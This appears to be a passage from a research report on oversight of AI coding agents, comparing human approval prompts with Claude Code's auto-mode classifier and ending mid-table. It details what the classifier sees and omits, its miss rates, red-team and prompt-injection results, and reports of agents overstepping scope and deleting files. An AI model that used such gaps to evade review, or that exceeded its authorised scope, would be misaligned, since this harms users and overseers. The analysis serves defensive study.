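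Even a user who watches an agent closely may interrupt it too late. Unlike approval, which comes before an action, an interruption usually comes after the user has seen something go wrong. That is soon enough when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but of little use when it deletes something in a fraction of a second. How much this matters depends on how many actions can't be undone. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' own agents, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is one call in 125, and most of those were presumably intended.

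Watching also requires the user to be there. In a survey that Murphy-Hill and colleagues used to interpret their results, a senior Microsoft developer described tasks that took 10 to 15 minutes per attempt and said "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task", including meetings. Others described running several pieces of work at once. Developers who work this way review the results afterwards, which can be a good way to check code but is too late to stop a harmful command from running. The longest stretches of unattended work are also getting longer. The top 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

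By May 2026 Anthropic had become less confident in watching an agent as a substitute for approving each action. It described the same combination of more auto-approval and more interruptions, but added that this "too is fallible", because users need enough technical skill and attention to notice that the agent has gone off course. It expected noticing to get harder as agents wrote more ambitious commands and people ran several agents at once. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' practices, proposes as a hypothesis for others to test that people who watch and interrupt read approval requests less closely.

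A more favourable explanation is that the agents got better and users noticed. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But if that fully explained the change, people should still check most closely where mistakes would do the most harm. Anthropic's February data offer only a rough test of this, because complex tasks aren't always dangerous and approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude tended to detect human involvement where there was none. Still, the decline provides no evidence that people concentrate their oversight on difficult work.

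A deliberate switch from approving each step to watching the agent work would best explain why some people have turned the prompts off. It explains less well why people who still receive prompts approve 97% of them, or why others keep manual mode on with rules so broad that little is left to check. For a large minority of Claude Code users, at least, step-by-step approval has lost much of its effect. Some of them now supervise the agent's progress instead, but nobody has published figures on how well that catches dangerous actions.

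These conclusions are based mostly on data from one company's customers, who chose the product and use it mainly for software. Anthropic acknowledges that code changes are unusually easy to test and undo, so watching the AI work may be less effective in law or medicine. The models also changed several times between the February and August figures.

The usage counts also don't measure harm, which Anthropic studied separately, using a test with 1,053 paid testers and a comparison of flagged sessions. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container, an isolated environment, so that Claude Code can run unattended without approvals. A session in bypass mode inside that container may be safer than a manual session on a laptop that holds the passwords to a live database. The 25% of sessions that start in bypass mode could include many that run in such a container, or almost none.

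## Experiments comparing human approval with automatic review

Automatic review improves on approval prompts only if the classifier stops more dangerous actions than the user would have, without blocking much more legitimate work. Anthropic published several tests of this when it made auto mode the default in August 2026. Independent researchers have tested people and classifiers under other conditions.

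### How auto mode reviews an action

Many actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's saved rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the action through. Auto mode suspends overly broad allow rules. Claude Code then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. Almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.

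Narrow allow rules approve commands without sending them to the classifier. Anthropic warns that such a rule can let through a destructive option that its author didn't anticipate. A stricter setting suspends every allow rule for shell commands, but each command then has to wait for a check.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removed the results because a file or web page might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks context. For example, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

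The decision starts with a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons about the same material. In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, the fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own employees' work. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

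By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deploying to a live system, deleting cloud storage in bulk or overwriting the history of a shared code repository. Users can clear most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite the repository's history, but asking it to overwrite the history of a named branch does.

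Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, which it calls hard denies. The built-in hard deny covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies, but an organisation that replaces the default list instead of extending it loses the built-in protection. Claude Code also has a separate check for commands that would delete a home folder or an entire disk. No allow rule can approve a command that this check detects, and the software refuses the command if the user doesn't answer the terminal prompt within two minutes.

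When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If no user is present, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For its largest test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions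 on the same commands.

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier caught 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only six of the commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve every command would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. People and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. People caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

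Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because even early in a session they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some testers may have been used to approving prompts in their ordinary work, and others may not have recognised the danger. The fall to 5% could also reflect which testers were left, since people who approve quickly get through more prompts and are more likely to see the dangerous command late. Anthropic did not report how the vendor chose when to show it.

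With this many testers, the 95% interval around 13.6% runs only from about 12% to 16%, so chance is not a serious worry. The setting is a bigger problem, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command. By Herley's reasoning, they had little incentive to read the prompts. Developers protecting their own files might do better, but even three times as many catches would bring them only to 41%, which would not change the ranking. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew somebody was evaluating them.

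The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it had built to block particular kinds of action. The classifier could also recognise a clearly dangerous command without knowing what the user wanted. Anthropic did not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, most of the 116 misses could have come from one or two of them.

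The experiment also tested only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. The 0.4% false positive rate from March suggests that auto mode didn't get its score that way, although that figure came from an earlier version and from Anthropic's staff.

### Other experiments on human oversight

People did better in a smaller independent experiment, but still approved many unwanted actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time, whereas Anthropic's testers approved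 86% of dangerous commands.

Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, and they answered only 18 prompts. More than a third of the prompts were for unrequested actions, so refusing was a normal part of the task. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. Yan's unrequested actions were also milder. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many people might welcome. Without that call, the approval rate falls to 32%.

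Yan also tested whether people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. For some participants, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten for them to review, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so there was no sign that the filter made them more careful. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and a filter might still help in a session with hundreds.

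Another group of participants wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about under those rules. People reported feeling in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to whether a control works.

People can miss problems even when they try to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking of their own, but their checks were often too general to reveal the defect, such as rerunning the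 example provided. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants reviewed finished code, which allows more time and thought than an approval prompt. This suggests that slowing people down at the prompt would not be enough, because they also need to know what to look for. Participants with more programming skill caught more defects, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

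Dissanayake and colleagues also found that a visible failure made people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence at most. If it holds up, employers could expect very little extra vigilance from staff after a near miss.

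Supervision helps in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate websites by reading the screen. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs when they were supervising the agent. They also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### When the classifier doesn't know what the user wanted

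The classifier's main difficulty is determining what the user has agreed to. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode missed in March, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of a shared branch.

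*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in the automatic reviewers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The 128 tasks included cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and many of the requests were deliberately vague. For instance, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying that only their own should go. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

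Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again. Approvals of out-of-scope actions fell sharply, and so did false positives.

| Automatic reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
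|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The 67% for Claude Code differs from the 54% in the live runs because the reviewer's decisions vary between passes. On three passes over the same 24 actions, it approved 13, 10 and 16.

These high rates are consistent with the 89% from Anthropic's experiment. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the reviewer had no way to know about it, but the user would have known. Human approval has the advantage that users know their own intentions. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this advantage because it used commands that any attentive reader could recognise as dangerous. Knowing their own intentions helps little if users don't read the prompt.

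Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help the reviewers. Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 fresh runs with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. But Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the stated limits were always complete and correct, while real users will forget some.

A reviewer can also recognise the user's limits without enforcing them. Even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible.

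### Harm in real sessions

Experiments with invented tasks can't measure how much harm occurs in ordinary use, so Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from account holders who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 on the severity scale of 0 to 10.

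Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

This evidence comes from people doing their own work, unlike the experiment with paid testers. But Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode, and people may choose manual approval when the work is risky. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users behave this way, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm even if manual approval works well.

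Looking only at flagged sessions can also mislead, because the two modes may not be flagged equally often. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions are flagged, and 63 of those contain serious harm, while 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions are flagged, and 72 of those do. These invented numbers match Anthropic's percentages, yet auto mode would have caused slightly more harm overall. This could happen if a block by the classifier made a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic could resolve the question by publishing the number of harmful sessions per thousand of all sessions in each mode, for similar kinds of work.

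One bias may make auto mode look worse than it is. Its sessions tend to run longer without a pause, so each may include more actions and more chances to do harm. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode did not make things worse for the people who chose it, but it can't show that switching modes would cut serious harm by more than half.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

A classifier's record on accidents is weak evidence of how well it will resist attackers, because they look for whatever it handles badly. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week trial in which Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it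 again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

On the unseen attacks, the stronger classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is probably a little low, because it includes attacks Anthropic used to improve the classifier. If the miss rate on the unseen set also started at 12%, the reported changes would have reduced it to nearly 8%. Anthropic cautions against reading either the 12% or the 7% as the miss rate in normal use, since Apollo designed its attacks to find failures.

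Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists questions that the trial raised for anyone building such a classifier. One is when the classifier should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it stops a lot of harmless work, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to catch it. Another is how to get informed consent from someone whose agent may work for days.

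Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection through instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. Anthropic did not see the 72 scenarios in advance. Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times.

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude models in auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
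| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Full Access | 19.03% |

Auto mode's strong result is mostly due to the underlying models, which also resisted almost every attack in bypass mode, so the classifier could add very little. The Codex results are better evidence of the value of automatic review, which cut successful attacks by about two thirds. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon after the test, so its current rate may be different.

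Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence, assuming the attempts were independent. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar results. If the results were always identical, there would be only 72 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 4%. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study auto mode and adapt. Within weeks of the announcement, Willison (2026) reported that Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that worked, by Rehberger's account, 80% of the time. Willison and Rehberger both concluded that agents exposed to attackers need a sandbox as well.

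### The remaining 11%

Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but objected that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, and decided to look for ways of running agents without access to anything that could cause serious harm.

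How much auto mode's 11% miss rate matters depends on how many dangerous commands the agents propose. In the invented example of an employer with 150 developers, each sending 100 prompts a day, one dangerous command in 5,000 prompts would mean three a day. At the rates from Anthropic's experiment, human approval would let through about 2.6 of them a day, and auto mode about one every three days. Auto mode would be a large improvement, but an employer could not accept it if one missed command might destroy a customer database.

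Anthropic also recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, even though people in an experiment caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The advice makes sense if the person has only a few actions to review, knows what each should do and has a strong reason to read it. None of Anthropic's tests measured that kind of careful review, so they don't show that the classifier would do better.

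A deployer can combine human approval with automatic review by adding ask rules, which make Claude Code prompt the user before the most serious actions, even in auto mode. But these rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same action written another way. Removing the agent's access to the live system is a stronger protection because it doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous command.

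### Do users relax further?

Rasmussen's account of safety margins suggests that people will use up some of the protection that auto mode gives them. Vorwerck's customer interviews show signs of this. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

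The same customers are also cautious in some cases. The Nuro engineer goes back to approving actions himself when the agent's comments will reach colleagues, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Justified trust should look like this, but Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional post, which would be unlikely to feature less careful users.

Auto mode can still be safer than human approval even if people relax when using it. In Anthropic's experiment, people let through 86% of dangerous commands, while the classifier let through 11%. At those rates, auto mode would lose its advantage only if it led agents to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands. Longer runs and parallel sessions increase the number of attempts, but nobody has measured by how much.

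The prompts that remain could also become a weak point. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block by the classifier, and Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Users who find most blocks mistaken have good reason to approve the next blocked action without much thought, as people did with Herley's certificate warnings. They may also have been away for an hour and have little idea what the agent was doing. Yan's participants followed every step of a short simulated day and still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a model passed on to them.

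## What surveys and failure reports say about the reasons

Usage records and experiments can measure how often people approve an action, but not why. To find out, researchers have asked developers and read public complaints about agents that damaged files. People don't always know why they skipped a check, and may not admit it when they do, so their answers and complaints need to be compared with the measurements.

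### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a study by researchers at two American universities, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The researchers recruited through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that supplies paid survey participants. They discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly responses from the LinkedIn group that took less than 13 minutes on a questionnaire designed to take 20 to 30. This may have excluded some honest fast readers, but the main results pointed the same way in both recruitment groups.

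Respondents reported how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools, so developers took more care over some requests than others.

Respondents who reviewed code carefully were only slightly more careful when approving actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The six-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

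Code may be easier to check because developers can return to it, whereas an approval prompt requires them to predict, in the middle of a task, what an action will do. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line views of what changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of sensitive action without close review. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so most had no routine way to catch later what they had missed at the prompt.

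Approving an action without close review is sometimes sensible, such as when the action is familiar and harmless. But the survey didn't ask about allow rules, and a developer who had already saved them for harmless commands would have been describing the riskier commands that were left.

### Why awareness of incidents doesn't explain carelessness

Nearly three quarters of the developers surveyed had heard of at least one security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. Surprisingly, 70% of this group often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none.

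The study reports this difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a behaviour are the number of people who do it divided by the number who don't. Among the aware developers, 103 often approved without close review and 44 didn't, so the odds were about 2.3. Among the others, 20 did and 26 didn't, so the odds were about 0.77. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 3. After adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited, it was 2.76, with a 95% interval from 1.32 to 5.78 (n = 183).

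If the starting point is 43%, an odds ratio of 2.76 means that about 68% of aware developers would approve without close review. That makes them about 1.6 times as likely to do so, not 2.76 times. The ends of the interval correspond to roughly 50% and 82%, so the association could be slight or very strong.

The survey also doesn't show that awareness of incidents makes people careless, because everyone answered only once and it can't establish which came first. A developer who approves commands without reading them is more likely to suffer an incident, and so to know of one. Someone whose agents do a lot of risky work may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The adjustment for frequency of use would only partly remove that effect, because two people who use agents daily can face very different numbers of prompts. Some people also tick more boxes than others in a survey.

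For the same reasons, the result can't show that warnings are useless. They might help a little, but other differences between the two groups could hide the benefit. An employer could test whether warnings help by briefing a random half of its developers on past incidents and comparing the two halves' results on seeded tests.

### How developers explain their decisions

The survey did not ask people why they approved actions without close review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues came closer to doing so in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others about the answers that recurred. Of those 115, 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

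In that survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third of respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee saw no way to go through all the requests and "stopped caring" after many similar ones. Another said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

Some interviewees also reviewed less carefully when facing a deadline. One with three hours to deliver a piece of work said "I'm not going to read anything", and would let the agent generate the code, test that it worked and ship it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

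People also relaxed their oversight because they trusted the agent or the environment it worked in. About a third of respondents watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable, and 57% were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. A larger share, 82%, were more likely to grant one if the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to prompts because they relied on such an environment.

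Some 77% of respondents also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The testers were different people with less at stake, but a rule such as "always check deletions" works only if the person notices that a prompt involves a deletion, and someone who skims may not.

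The survey itself contains a similar gap, with 48% saying they read requests carefully and 70% saying they paid close attention to permissions. The different wording could explain this, or people may give a more flattering answer when the question is more general.

Salerno and colleagues warn providers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. A product that learns from a user's past clicks could take approvals given during one rushed afternoon as standing permission.

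### Checking something else instead

Some developers skip one check because they believe another has already covered it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent work.

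The researchers think this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. That explanation may be out of date, since agents now run for much longer. In the 2026 survey of 203 developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for stepping in, while far more had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task.

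The developers in the Dhanorkar study used four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and code for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The first shortcut may help explain why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. A developer who has argued over a plan and expects the agent to follow it has less reason to read each command. But a plan to "remove the old files" doesn't specify which command the agent will run or which files it will treat as old.

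Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is more worrying, because people check its work least on the subjects where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether such habits were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, and eventually described them as imperfect but necessary. This is a generous reading, since they didn't measure how many errors got through. The second shortcut looks especially weak given the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which developers missed most of the hidden defects once the code had passed its automatic checks.

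### Reports of agents damaging files

Failure reports start from a specific event, whereas interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a common nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) Of these reports, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The collection excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

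Of the 290 reports, only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw without showing damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

User review was judged to have played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, so nobody was reading the prompts. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

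Zhong and colleagues think users turn prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. That is plausible, but a report can record that prompts were off without recording why. In some cases the reason is clearer. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In other cases the sandbox blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, and the software kept offering to rerun the command outside the sandbox. The researchers found that these repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether.

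The reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows the total number of sessions. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost draft, and they can't report a leaked password they never noticed. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but the difference could reflect how many people use each product or how readily they file reports.

The same problem affects the 80 reports with automatic approval, which make up 28% of the total. The reports cover 13 products over two years, and many involve no actual harm, so comparing this share with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode can't establish that turning off prompts adds almost no risk. The 28% may also be too low, since people who have lost their files may blame the product without mentioning that they had turned off its prompts.

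### Taking work outside the employer's controls

Employees can also avoid a control by working outside the employer's systems, for instance by pasting a confidential document into a personal chatbot account. Security specialists call the use of unapproved AI tools "shadow AI".

Estimates of unsanctioned AI use depend heavily on the question asked. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees in which 76% used AI tools they had found themselves. Many of them may have broken no rule, since 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) cites a much lower figure, with 27% of government professionals using tools their organisation has not sanctioned.

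University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is a far larger survey, with about 48,000 respondents. Among employees who use AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites its findings that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. But 56% had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to, so some of the rule-breaking was probably due to ignorance.

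Breaches such as uploading company information to public tools were most common where employers had banned generative AI. Under a ban, 67% of employees reported such breaches, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. However, the figures cover people who use AI, which weakens the evidence for this. Employees who obeyed a ban would be left out of the figures, so those who remained would mostly be people who ignored it. Some employers may also have introduced bans in response to breaches. Samsung, for example, banned generative AI tools in 2023 after it found that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

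AI training was also associated with more rule-breaking, as awareness of incidents was among developers. Of the employees with AI training, 63% reported inappropriate or complacent use, compared with 46% of those without. A difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. Trained employees were also more likely to check AI output critically, so training hasn't simply made them careless.

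Speed is the reason employees give most plainly. TechRound reports a survey by the staffing company SThree in which 81% of UK tech workers said they understood the dangers of unapproved AI tools and 50% used them every week, so at least 31% did both. In the same survey, 39% depended on the tools to speed up their work, and 17% said they would struggle to meet deadlines without them. In a survey by the security company BlackFog, reported in TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026), 60% of respondents would accept security risks to work faster or meet deadlines. BlackFog has a commercial interest in such findings, but they agree with SThree's.

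A ban can hurt some employees much more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whose employers had banned generative AI. Three had used it anyway on their personal laptops. One said they could either use it in secret and keep the job, or not use it and risk being slower. Another participant, to whom colleagues sometimes reported, had "turned a blind eye" to others' use.

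Senior staff may make a rule look optional by breaking it themselves. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a survey of more than 1,000 US employees in which 59% used unapproved AI tools. Among the executives and senior managers surveyed, the figure was 93%.

### Comparing the reasons

These studies used different questions and surveyed different groups of people, so their percentages can't be used to rank the reasons. Saving time is the most widely reported reason. Developers give it for skimming prompts, and employees give it for using personal accounts. It is also easy to admit, because it makes the person sound busy. The effort of supervising an AI may make people more inclined to save time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, half the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Respondents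 who found approval requests and other interruptions more tiring were somewhat more likely to report this.

Deadline pressure differs from the everyday burden of permission prompts because it should ease once the work is delivered. If a developer skims prompts before a deadline but reads them properly again the following week, the employer's schedule is a large part of the cause. An allow rule saved under that pressure, or a switch to bypass mode, can stay in effect after the deadline has passed.

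Unclear prompts are the only one of these reasons that more time would not fix. The evidence for them also depends less on people's excuses, since Zhong and colleagues could often examine the command the user had been shown. Surveys probably understate this problem, because people who approve prompts without reading them don't find out that the prompts are unclear.

Trust is a harder reason to judge. Watching an agent less closely after a long run of good work can be reasonable. A vendor's reputation is a weaker reason to do so, because it is little evidence of whether a particular command fits what the user wanted.

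People mention a sandbox, a test suite, or another team that set up the agent, but they rarely say outright that safety is somebody else's job. This is much what Rasmussen's account of layered defences would predict. Still, 46% of the 203 developers worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Their reliance on other layers may be justified, but Salerno and colleagues could not confirm this because they worked from people's own accounts and did not inspect their settings. In 41 of the 290 failure reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work, either blocking legitimate commands or leaving files inside it open to damage.

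## How complaints, bypasses and user feedback moved providers' own safeguards

Customers, attackers, governments and competitors give providers reasons to change their safeguards. Two cases are documented publicly in enough detail to trace these pressures. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with unusually strict filters, then changed the model's safeguards three times in two months. In 2025 OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT using customers' ratings, then withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered users.

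### A cautious launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In April it had limited its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of companies that defend critical software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Fable 5 made similar abilities available to the public, with safety classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the user saw a notice and an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

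In its launch post, Anthropic warned that its cautiously set classifiers would catch some harmless requests and said it hoped to narrow them soon. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, a change it later said had hurt it with customers.

The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But Anthropic had blocked nearly all biology, so a biologist could see a fallback in almost every session, while a novelist might never see one. Users complained at once, and three days after the launch Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users found the safeguards too broad.

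### What a wider margin buys

An invented example shows why a provider might tolerate so many complaints, and why it would find them hard to resist. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. One classifier setting catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. A setting with a wider safety margin catches 99% of the harmful requests but flags 5% of the harmless ones.

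| | Narrower margin | Wider margin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
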